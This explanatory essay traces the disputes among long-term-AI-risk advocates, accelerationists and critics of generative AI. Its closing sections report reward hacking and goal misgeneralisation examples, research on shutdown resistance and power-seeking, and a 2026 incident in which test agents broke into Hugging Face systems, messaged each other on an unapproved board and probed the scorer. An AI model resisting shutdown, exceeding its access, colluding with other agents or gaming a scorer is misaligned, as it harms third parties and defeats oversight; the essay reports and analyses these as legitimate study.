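# Long-term AI risk, accelerationism and the critics of generative AI

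## The parties to the dispute and how it began

Generative AI systems produce text, images, code or other content from patterns in their training data. Many of the best-known products, including ChatGPT, run on large language models. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have argued publicly about what these systems are and what to do about them. Three groups do much of the arguing. Long-term-risk advocates prioritize the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Accelerationists believe that faster AI development is better on balance. Critics of generative AI believe that companies oversell the current systems, that the systems do harm, or both.

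Long-term-risk advocates and accelerationists differ in how optimistic they are about AI, but both expect it to become enormously capable. Many critics of generative AI think both groups are wrong about that.

### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. After "The ship sailed into the", a good model assigns a high probability to "harbour", a lower one to "night" and almost none to "seventeen".

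Training starts with random weights and a huge collection of text. The software feeds in a passage and compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next. The error is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so it is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. An algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens. The model learns whatever it does of French grammar or the rules of chess because they help predict the next token, not because anyone programmed them in. To produce text, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again.

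After this stage, a model can continue text but is not yet good at answering questions. Given a question, it may produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. So developers train it further. In instruction tuning, they collect requests with good replies and run the same next-token training on them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, people or software score them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Scores can come from human preferences, usually through a second model trained to predict which of two answers people would choose, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

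"Text predictor" is an accurate description of a language model after the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning then favours output that scores highly over output that resembles existing text, although the model still emits one token at a time. The groups disagree about how much this difference matters.

### Two research fields, and whether they were ever one

Two academic fields supply most of the arguments about risk. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, attributes the difference between them mostly to emphasis. AI safety centres on what happens once AI is capable enough to rival humanity for control, and AI ethics on problems with existing technology, such as bias, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and energy use. Häggström is a mathematician who places his own work mainly on the safety side. Many long-term-risk advocates and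 critics do no research in either field, and accelerationism has developed among investors, founders and online writers more than in universities.

Both fields took shape from the mid-2010s, as organisations began putting AI systems to use, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). Their origins were very different. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an existential risk. AGI is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, and an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned the worry into an engineering agenda of five problems, including reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing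 what its designers wanted. Much of the field now goes by the name of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Roytburg and Miller also stress the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and of longtermism, a view within that movement that improving the far future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it.

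AI ethics came from critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Early work in the field typically examined systems already in use, such as facial recognition that worked worse for some races than for others. The field's two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, both began in 2018 (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*).

Safety and ethics researchers look for different faults in the same system. If a bank's software turned down too many applicants from poor districts, a safety researcher, on Roytburg and Miller's account, would tend to suspect that the developers gave the system the wrong objective. An ethics researcher would look at the history of lending in the data and ask whose interests the objective served.

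Outsiders can mistake these debates for a single subject. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who took a year's leave to work on safety at OpenAI, admitted in a November 2022 talk that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonymous. By the time of the talk, Häggström reports, Aaronson had learned that the two communities "despise each other".

Roytburg and Miller call the gap a "schism". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington whom TIME ranks among the AI industry's "most formidable critics", called that framing ahistorical in a blog post excerpted by the technology site OODA Loop. In her view, the two sides were never one group that could split. Histories of the two communities support her, including Roytburg and Miller's own. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) also trace the communities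 to different parent disciplines, and add that in many cases their members have never had any substantial dealings with each other. The hostility is therefore closer to a dispute between strangers who both claim the word "responsible" for different work.

### From Google to the manifesto, 2020–2023

The first public fight was over the social and environmental harms of ever larger language models, not extinction. In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who jointly led Google's AI ethics team, wrote a paper on these harms with Bender and others, published in 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic parrot" became a catchphrase for a model that strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper, and her employment there ended in early December 2020.

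Timnit Gebru and Google disagree about how she left the company. Gebru says that Google fired her after she sent colleagues an email accusing it of paying lip service to diversity (Kahn, 2020, *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*). Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that she had offered to resign and that the company had accepted. He also wrote that her paper "ignored too much relevant research", including work on how to mitigate the problems it raised. Gebru called Google's review of the paper opaque and irregular. By 4 December 2020, more than 1,400 people had signed a letter supporting her, nearly 600 of them Google employees.

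It is clearer that Google dismissed Mitchell. *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021) reported on 19 February 2021 that Google had confirmed ending her employment and had accused her of moving confidential documents and other employees' private data off its network. Mitchell had used automated software to search emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru. That same week Google put its scattered AI ethics teams under one executive, Marian Croak. The paper came out at FAccT in March.

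Accounts of what happened differ, but Google, which built large language models, lost both leaders of its ethics team within three months of a dispute over a paper on the risks of such models. The episode contributed to many critics' distrust of what AI companies say about responsibility. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

The safety side entered the headlines in March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute's page dates the letter 22 March, while the parrots authors say it was published on 28 March. The letter urged all AI laboratories to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and urged governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories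 would not. During the pause, developers and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols. Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk signed early, and the letter has since reached 31,810 signatures. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), the institute explained that it did not want to ban AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market.

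The letter opens by stating that AI systems can pose profound risks to society and humanity, "as shown by extensive research". *Stochastic Parrots* is the first paper in the list of research.

Mitchell, whose research the letter cited, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and served the institute's supporters. She added: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." On 31 March, Mitchell and her co-authors on the parrots paper published a joint reply through DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. They also agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about AI. But they rejected the talk of "powerful digital minds" as fearmongering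 and hype, and blamed it on longtermism. They wanted regulators to look at exploited workers, data taken without permission, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

The two sides proposed overlapping policies but could not sign the same letter, because they disagreed about what kind of harm the policies were supposed to guard against.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a single sentence that named the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority beside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who headed the companies closest to building the technology. The statement contains no request for a pause, which must have made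 it easier for them to sign. In the press release the center also called it crucial to address the harms people already feel. The camps overlapped, since one of the lesser-known signatories was Marian Croak, the executive to whom Google had handed its ethics teams two years before.

Accelerationists had been organising in the meantime, mostly online. A pseudonymous newsletter of May 2022 is the earliest known trace of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, whose name is a play on effective altruism. The best-known statement of the wider outlook is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October 2023 by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz. Andreessen (2023) argued that technology is the only lasting source of growth and that slowing AI causes deaths. The first two "patron saints" he named were pseudonymous e/acc writers. He treated the two quarrelling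 camps as parts of a single campaign, listing both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the slogans he blamed for sixty years of demoralisation.

### Labels that mislead

Writers often describe safety as concerned with the "long term" and ethics with the "near term". People on both sides have reason to dislike these labels. Bristow and colleagues point out that bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future, so they are not especially near-term, and that the label can imply that the people who work on them are short-sighted. "Long-term" flatters people who work on safety, but it is probably inaccurate, because systems that escape their operators' control may do serious damage within a decade.

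Häggström argues that calling an event "long-term" invites confusion when leading experts think it may come this decade, and he proposes dropping the term. In 2020 the most respected forecast, by Ajeya Cotra, put the median arrival of transformative AI about three decades away, but by 2024 many estimates had fallen to single-digit years. Long-term-risk advocates have kept the name for want of a better one, though the size of the catastrophe they fear unites them far more than its date does.

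The labels "ethics" and "safety" are not much better, because longtermism is itself a position in ethics, and a biased police system is a safety problem for the person it misidentifies. Bristow and colleagues argue that the two sides disagree mainly because they differ on how likely AI is to escape human control. In their view, disputes about urgency, funding and regulation largely follow from that difference, though the sides also differ in their values.

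Their point about likelihood is useful, but it combines three separate questions: how capable AI will become, how soon, and whether anyone should slow it down. Someone who expects superhuman AI only in fifty years may want strict limits today because the preparations will take that long, while someone who expects it in three years may want it sooner.

| Group | How capable will AI become? | How soon? | Should anyone slow it? |
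|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term-risk advocates | As capable as people, then more so, perhaps beyond human control | Estimates vary; by 2024 many were under ten years | Often yes, by a pause or by strict conditions; some want safety work and rules without a halt |
| Accelerationists | Far beyond present systems, to enormous benefit | Soon, if nobody obstructs it | No; delay has victims too |
| Critics of generative AI | Much less than the other groups claim, or at least nobody has shown otherwise | Many reject the question as part of the hype | Speed is the wrong subject; regulate the companies and what they do now |

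The agreement in the first column appears in the documents of 2023. The pause letter contains a warning about "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and Andreessen believes that "we are poised for an intelligence takeoff". Both positions assume that AI could become far more powerful, but they differ on whether to hurry it along. The Stochastic Parrots authors rejected both that assumption and the choice between slowing down and speeding up, writing that AI development is "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run".

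These are tendencies, and people within each group disagree. Long-term-risk advocates differ most over whether to slow AI development. The men who run OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement while competing to build the systems it concerns. The Future of Life Institute first called for a six-month pause, but by September 2025 it wanted superintelligence prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Critics differ most over how capable the systems are. Some would grant that they work well but object to who bears the burden. At the other extreme, Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, denies that the term "AI" refers to any coherent set of technologies, existing or near at hand. If she is right, there is no single thing called AI whose progress anyone could forecast, speed up or pause.

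## The critics' case against generative AI

Critics of generative AI object to it for different reasons. Some argue from the nature of language, some from the design of the systems, and others from who profits when the public believes in them. A good reply to one argument may not answer the others, and a few of these critics reject each other's reasoning outright.

### The octopus

The argument from meaning comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), where NLU stands for natural language understanding. The paper won the award for best theme paper at that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Most people know it by its central character, an octopus, and Weil calls it "the octopus paper" in a profile of Bender for *New York* magazine.

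Bender and Alexander Koller, a fellow computational linguist, start by separating form from meaning. Form is the observable part of a language, such as ink on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning connects those forms to something beyond them. Bender and Koller define it as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker can use it to convey. On this definition, understanding an expression means working out i from e.

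In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and message each other by telegraph along an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see either island, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. After listening for long enough, it can predict very accurately how B will reply to A.

One day O cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks how B's own version turned out. O has never encountered a coconut or a rope and could not build anything from the message. It can still reply that the catapult is a great idea, because B has said similar things before, and A may be satisfied because she reads the meaning into the reply herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks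 and begs B to tell her how to make a weapon. To help, O would need to know what the words refer to and work out what can be done with such objects, but it has only ever had patterns in a signal.

Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. More text would not help, they argue, because the text does not contain what the system lacks. They make the same point by imagining a model that is trained on all the well-formed Java on GitHub, without seeing any program's inputs or outputs, and is then asked to run a program. Nothing in the model's training connected the code to what the code does.

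Some defenders of language models reply that people also learn a great deal from words alone. In a blog post of December 2021, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, compared the models to Deafblind people and cited Helen Keller to argue that no single sense is necessary for forming concepts. Bender (2026), in a set of lecture slides, complains that the comparison still appears in print, most recently in a *Nature* comment of February 2026. She objects that Keller had an inner life and relationships, which nobody has shown a language model to have, and that the analogy demeans Deafblind people by likening them to something plainly not human. She is right that Keller is a poor stand-in for O, the octopus, since Keller had touch and a teacher who spelled words into her hand while she handled the things they named. But that does not settle how much someone could learn about, say, colour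 from words alone, which is the part of the defenders' reply that bears on the octopus.

The claim that O lacks meaning follows from the definition, so no test score can refute it, and an opponent has to attack the definition instead. The claim that O fails when the bear arrives, however, is a prediction that evidence could refute. It would be false if a model trained only on text gave sound advice about unfamiliar emergencies, or worked out the output of programs unlike any it had seen. One could still insist that the model lacked meaning, but that would matter much less.

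Bender and Koller also accepted that a system might learn some meaning if its training data tied words to something outside language. Developers now train many models on images as well as text, and reward them when the programs they write pass their tests. It is debatable whether such a reward ties words to the world in the sense Bender and Koller meant, but "form alone" no longer accurately describes how companies train their best-known systems, and the strict version of the argument covers fewer of them than it did in 2020.

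### What the parrots paper argued

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models can be too big. Models were growing quickly at the time, from BERT's 340 million weights in 2019 to Switch-C's 1.57 trillion in 2021. Little of the paper concerns understanding, which may surprise readers who know only the phrase "stochastic parrots".

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" puts environmental harm first. It cites an earlier study, which estimated that training one translation model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. Because it includes the search, the 284-tonne figure is a poor guide to an ordinary training run. The study estimated that training BERT once used roughly as much energy as one flight across America. It also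 estimated that a tiny gain in translation quality, 0.1 points on the standard BLEU scale, required about $150,000 of computing.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" focused most on who would suffer the climate harm from large language models. It asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, to suffer the effects of ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

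Second, Bender and colleagues explained why even a huge collection of web text does not represent everyone. Internet access is uneven. OpenAI chose the training text for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Harassment drives some groups off the large sites, and the smaller sites they move to attract fewer links, so the software that collects web pages is less likely to find them. Filters can exclude still more writing by such groups. The developers of one widely used collection removed every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex, and so lost pages written by and for gay and transgender people. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to budget for documentation from the start and to collect only as much text as they could document.

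Models absorb the slant of the text they are trained on. Researchers had found that BERT linked phrases about disabled people with more negative words, and that GPT-3 could produce abuse even after a harmless prompt. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that audits would probably miss some biases, since an auditor has to know in advance which groups to check. It also warned of "value-lock", in which a model that is too expensive to retrain keeps older language in circulation after a social movement has changed how people talk.

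People make sense of language by imagining what its author knows and intends, and they do this by reflex, even when there is no author. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that a language model's text has no such intention behind it, which is why it called the model a parrot. The paper warned about fluent text circulating when nobody is accountable for its truth. Extremists could use models to fill message boards with posts from imaginary sympathisers. Readers could also miss errors in a machine translation because it was fluent. The paper cited the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew.

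"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) also complained of wasted research. Language models were doing well on tests of language understanding, but when other researchers removed accidental clues from the questions, they found that the models had been relying on those clues. The paper asked whether the field had learned anything about understanding or had been "led down the garden path".

These claims are independent of one another. Energy use is measurable, and the environmental complaint would be weaker if training used less energy or if the models benefited the people who bear the environmental harm. Good documentation of very large datasets would answer the complaint about data. The claim about readers would be weaker if people proved good at distrusting fluent but unreliable text. Most of these claims don't depend on whether models understand anything. A model with perfect understanding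 could still be wasteful to train and biased against disabled people, and it would be more useful to an extremist recruiter than a model that understood nothing.

### The phrase five years on

The phrase "stochastic parrots" has become much better known than the rest of the paper. In May 2026 Bender published *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, in which she says she has been following the phrase's use on social media, at first out of curiosity as a linguist, because it is rare to be able to watch a coinage from its beginning.

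Bender's view of the systems has barely changed. In her 2026 encyclopedia article, she accepts that today's chatbots are more complex than ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, but maintains that at a fundamental level they too only manipulate linguistic form. ELIZA followed simple rules, such as answering "You hate me" with "What makes you think I hate you?", yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

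She does say what it would take to change her verdict. Companies infer "reasoning" from scores on a finite set of tests, and she considers that inference unsupported without a theory of how the system, as built, produces right answers more often than chance. Without such a theory, the observer may be mistaking word prediction for reasoning. The standard is demanding but scientific, and researchers could in principle meet it by tracing how a model reached its answers. It is less clear that people should wait for a theory before relying on a tool in everyday life, since they used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

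Margaret Mitchell, who signed the 2021 paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", now puts the point differently. Mitchell (2026), in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot 🦜*, explains that the phrase was meant to name a mistake in reasoning, in which people associate fluency with intelligence and so conclude that models that produce fluent language are intelligent. This version is much easier to defend than Bender's, because fluency could be bad evidence of intelligence even if some fluent systems are intelligent.

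Other sympathisers have started to limit where they apply the phrase. Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and critic whom Bender cites, wrote in Cybernetic Forests' *on flocks* that he was "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" for agentic systems, in which language models plan steps, use tools and pass work to one another. He prefers "stochastic flocks", and felt vindicated when an Anthropic vice-president posted a diagram of how the agents in the company's programming tool fit together. By October 2026, the analogy had become so contested that Salvaggio (2026) was going back over the original passage line by line in *🎯🦜*.

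Opponents of the phrase "stochastic parrot" say that it described an earlier kind of model. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) points out that Bender and her co-authors coined it for models trained only to predict the next token, before developers routinely trained them further. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* finds the stochastic parrot claim refuted on some readings and valid on others.

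### Marcus and LeCun on the wrong design

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, think companies have committed to the wrong kind of system. Their objection is about engineering, so it does not depend on a theory of meaning.

Marcus has been making his version of the case since before language models worked well. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he described a small neural network trained to copy binary numbers. Its training examples are all even numbers, which end in 0. A child would spot the rule and copy an odd number correctly. Given 1111, the network tends to output 1110, because no training example had a 1 in the last place. Marcus thinks neural networks in general do well on cases that resemble their training data and become unreliable outside it, because they do not represent a rule as something that applies to any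 value. He expects larger language models to keep making confident mistakes for the same reason. He proposes a hybrid, usually called neurosymbolic AI, that combines neural networks with explicit rules, variables and stores of facts.

LeCun is more concerned with the physical world. He argues that text captures little of it, and that a small child has taken in more data through the eyes than a language model gets from all its training text. He wants machines to have a world model, an internal simulation that predicts the results of possible actions, so that they can test plans before acting.

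Yann LeCun's 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes a design in which one network compresses what the machine observes now into a short description, a second does the same for what it observes next, and a third learns to predict the second description from the first. Since the system doesn't have to predict every pixel, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the flutter of each leaf on a tree. He left Meta in late 2025 and founded a company to build systems along these lines.

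He has also argued against language models on the grounds that their errors compound. If each new token has a probability e of taking an answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, an answer of 100 tokens has about a 37% chance of staying on course. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and can't be corrected, and critics of the argument dispute both assumptions.

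Neither Marcus nor LeCun doubts that advanced AI is possible. Marcus wrote in the *New York Times* in 2015 that the brain is "a biological computer", and LeCun is trying to build machines that learn and plan as people do. Bender quotes Marcus's line as an example of a bad habit of thought. She groups it with a tweet by Sam Altman, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u", and Dario Amodei's vision of a "country of geniuses in a data center". She notes that people in each century have compared themselves to the machinery of their day, and Descartes described the nerves as hydraulics. Marcus is therefore closer to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic than to Bender on whether a machine could think at all.

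The two also disagree on policy. Marcus signed the March 2023 pause letter, while LeCun publicly refused to sign it and rejected its premise.

The critics' claims about capability are the easiest to test. They would be wrong if a language model of the present design, only larger and better trained, could reliably apply rules to cases far from its training data and carry out long plans without losing track of them.

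In practice, it is hard to decide what counts as the present design. Many language models can now write a short program and run it to get an exact answer. Someone who favours language models can reasonably call that a success for them, and Marcus can reasonably reply that the program is the kind of explicit symbolic machinery he asked for. A fair test would have to define the present design before the results came in.

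### The AI Con

Bender's other argument is political. She makes it in *The AI Con* (2025), written with Alex Hanna, a sociologist who resigned from Google after Gebru's departure and is now research director at DAIR. A Spanish edition followed in February 2026. According to El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), the book opens by telling readers that AI is a con, sold to them to enrich certain people. Bender and Hanna then argue that the systems are not intelligent, fail more often than companies admit and depend on thousands of remote workers, and that there is no reason to expect AI to bring about an apocalypse.

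The critics' suspicion begins with the term "artificial intelligence," which Bender traces to a funding proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. The applicants wanted to work on programming languages, neural networks and much else, and needed one label that would appeal to a funder and set them apart from the rival field of cybernetics. She believes the label still serves the same purpose. It covers chatbots, face matching and software that predicts the shape of proteins, so the apparent cleverness of chatbots lends credibility to unrelated products. Some of these are disreputable, such as software that is supposed to identify criminals from their faces.

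Bender is persuasive about the borrowed credibility. But she also says that the systems under the label are all separate and purpose-built, which is hard to reconcile with language models, since a single model can translate, summarise and write code. In 2021 she and her co-authors noted that developers could adapt one pretrained model to a range of tasks with very little extra data.

In an interview for El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), Bender said that people who think AI will kill everyone and people who think it will solve everything are telling the same story. Both say that AI is inevitable and imminent, and both assume that somebody has built an all-powerful machine or is about to. Journalists, she said, then ask only whether the machine will be good or bad. Bender considers this a fantasy that helps sell AI, because anyone who believes in a super-technology will want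 to buy it as soon as possible.

Ordinary vocabulary also helps make the story more persuasive. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), Bender and Nanna Inie object to saying that a system "reasons", "hallucinates" or even "makes mistakes". They revive the computer scientist Drew McDermott's 1976 argument that a programmer who names part of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what needs proving. McDermott advised calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still thinks it understands. Bender and Inie add that a sentence that describes software as acting obscures the people who built it and chose to use it.

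In September 2025 Albania's prime minister announced that a chatbot named Diella would count as a cabinet minister and decide public tenders, to prevent corruption. Bender argues that ordinary automation would be enough if those decisions were purely mechanical, but that if they call for judgement, as she thinks far more likely, elected politicians are avoiding a duty. She also criticises the hidden labour behind AI, citing an estimate that about 80% of the effort in a machine-learning product is work on data, much of it done by badly paid people. Mercor, a start-up that supplies expert workers to AI laboratories, reached a valuation of $10 billion in late 2025. Bender uses Ali Alkhatib's definition of AI as an ideological project to move authority away from individuals and towards centralised power. Alkhatib was answering Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who define AI by how the systems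 work and regard it as a normal technology that will change society gradually.

The complaints about labour and accountability concern what companies and governments do, and records of wages, contracts and decisions can confirm or refute them. They would remain serious even if the systems were highly capable. For example, Albanians could still want a minister they can vote out even if Diella's judgement were excellent.

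The claim that doom and abundance are one sales pitch is weaker, because a belief can be good for business and also true. Drug companies, for example, profit from the belief that vaccines work. To show that the premise doom and abundance share is false, Bender and Hanna need the argument from meaning, the argument from design or direct evidence of what the systems can do, all of which face the challenges already described. Opponents who call the whole position "denialism" think the evidence of what the systems can do already contradicts it. The sales-pitch theory's account of motive would also be weaker if companies repeatedly gave up revenue because of the dangers they warn about, or if people with nothing to sell reached the same conclusions about risk.

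### Useful, but worth it?

Molly White, a software engineer and writer best known for cataloguing the failures of the cryptocurrency business, holds a milder view. In her April 2024 essay *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?*, she wrote that she had tried the tools and found them handy for proofreading and small programming jobs, as long as she checked the results, but disliked their writing. She judged that these modest benefits did not justify the energy the tools consume, the exploitation of the workers behind them and the flood of junk text they make possible.

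White weighs the benefits of generative AI against the burdens it imposes, so her argument doesn't depend on a theory of meaning or a conspiracy. Her judgement should change when those benefits and burdens do. The tools have improved a good deal since she wrote, which counts in their favour, but a fair calculation would also include the burdens imposed by improving them and who bore them.

Bender rejects this sort of balance. In August 2026 she announced a newsletter article, written with Decca Muldowney, on how to leave the "untenable, uncomfortable middle ground" for firm resistance to "AI" (Bender, 2026). Better tools would weaken White's objection but have little effect on Bender's, because she also objects to the power of the companies that sell them.

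## The case for giving priority to long-term AI risk

To Bender and Hanna, warnings of AI catastrophe are half of a sales pitch. Long-term-risk advocates do have an argument behind the warnings, though, and it doesn't depend on whether a machine understands what it writes. Versions differ, but most come down to five premises:

1. AI may soon exceed people at most work, including long projects that need planning.
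2. Its goals may not be ours, because developers can't reliably give a system the goals they have in mind.
3. A capable agent with almost any goal gains from having more resources and from avoiding shutdown.
4. People may then fail to correct it, since it has reason to resist and may be able to.
5. Preparation takes time, so it has to begin before anyone knows whether the danger is real.

Advocates use "goal" to mean an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably tends towards, however the system works internally. In this sense, a chess program has the goal of checkmate.

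Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out a leading version of the argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which has six premises and covers the period to 2070. Carlsmith claims that there will be strong incentives to build the AI systems he describes, and that losing control to them would be an existential catastrophe. Some philosophers deny that it would be a catastrophe, for instance because the machines that replaced people might be wiser and more numerous.

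Carlsmith judges each premise assuming the earlier ones hold, so the probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each of the six premises a 90% chance should put the conclusion at about 53%, while someone who gives each 60% should put it at just under 5%. Two people can therefore find every step more likely than not and still disagree tenfold about the danger. Carlsmith's own estimate was about 5% in 2021, and he raised it to above 10% the following year.

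### What present systems can test

Each new model provides a little evidence for or against the forecast about capability. Guesses about when AI will exceed people at most work range from a few years away, as in the scenario AI 2027, to many decades away.

The premise about goals has the best support, because researchers have seen it hold in small systems. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomatoes. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. The developers had rewarded the wrong thing, but a system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe a model that learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the stage. When researchers moved the coin, the model still headed right, because it had learned a goal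 that matched the intended one only when the coin was in its original place. Neither fault did any harm, since the researchers could switch the system off or change its training.

Advocates expect that ease of correction to disappear, and today's systems can't show whether they are right. A model that fails to resist shutdown now may have no tendency to resist, or it may not be good enough at resisting, in which case its failure is no reassurance about its successors.

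Whether preparation takes time depends more on institutions than on machines. Shulman and Thornley worry that companies and countries in a race will cut corners. They also point to a "winner's curse," in which several developers each estimate the danger of releasing a system, and the one that underestimates it most is the most likely to release it.

### From useful power to catastrophic power

The argument depends most on the third premise, usually called instrumental convergence, and philosophers have spent the most effort on it. Resources and continued existence are useful for so many goals that we can expect an agent to seek them even if we don't know its goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the value of continued existence with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

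Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to make the idea exact by asking what an agent would do if its goals were drawn at random, with no bias towards any outcome, and it always chose the best means to them. In a simplified case, one path leads only to outcome A, while another leaves B, C and D open. Each of the four is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so it takes the second path three times out of four. Shutdown resembles outcome A in that it closes off all the other outcomes.

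Tarsney concludes that the premise contains some truth but may be less useful for prediction than advocates hope. If one path leaves outcomes B and C open and another leaves D and E open, neither gives the agent more power for every possible goal, so its choice depends on what it wants. He thinks the premise is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. He is also unsure how much weight the wider argument deserves, partly because alignment may not be very hard.

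And developers don't draw goals at random. They train for particular ones, so a default tendency matters only if training fails to remove it.

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but argues that little follows from this. He writes that money would help him with nearly everything he wants, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To conclude that AI threatens catastrophe, advocates must show that a wide range of AI agents would seek power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity, which is a far stronger claim than that power is useful. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that the usefulness of survival doesn't imply that agents would accept an existential catastrophe in order to survive.

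Thorstad also doubts that future systems will misread instructions as badly as the tomato agent did. Russell had imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer fast and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, the model refused on sensible moral grounds. This is decent evidence that language models can identify what people would object to, but weaker evidence about how they will act. Developers may have trained a model much more thoroughly for answering hypothetical questions than for behaving well after several hours on a hard task, or the reverse.

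Researchers have started to measure the behaviour directly. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish report in a 2026 paper, cited in *ShutdownMod* (2026), that incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier models. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had already asked whether the group's 2025 results were caused by self-preservation or merely by ambiguous instructions. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), which measures how readily AI agents resort to instrumental behaviour of this kind, cites both sides. Ambiguity would be the more reassuring explanation, because a developer can rewrite an instruction. But the premise never required a fear of death, since Russell's coffee line describes a system that gets round a shutdown because it has a task to finish.

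### The incidents of 2026

Since the summer of 2026, advocates have also been able to cite events outside the laboratory. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in a test of cyber skills broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and then moved to contain them.

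METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its investigation on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board nobody had approved, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to get the answers.

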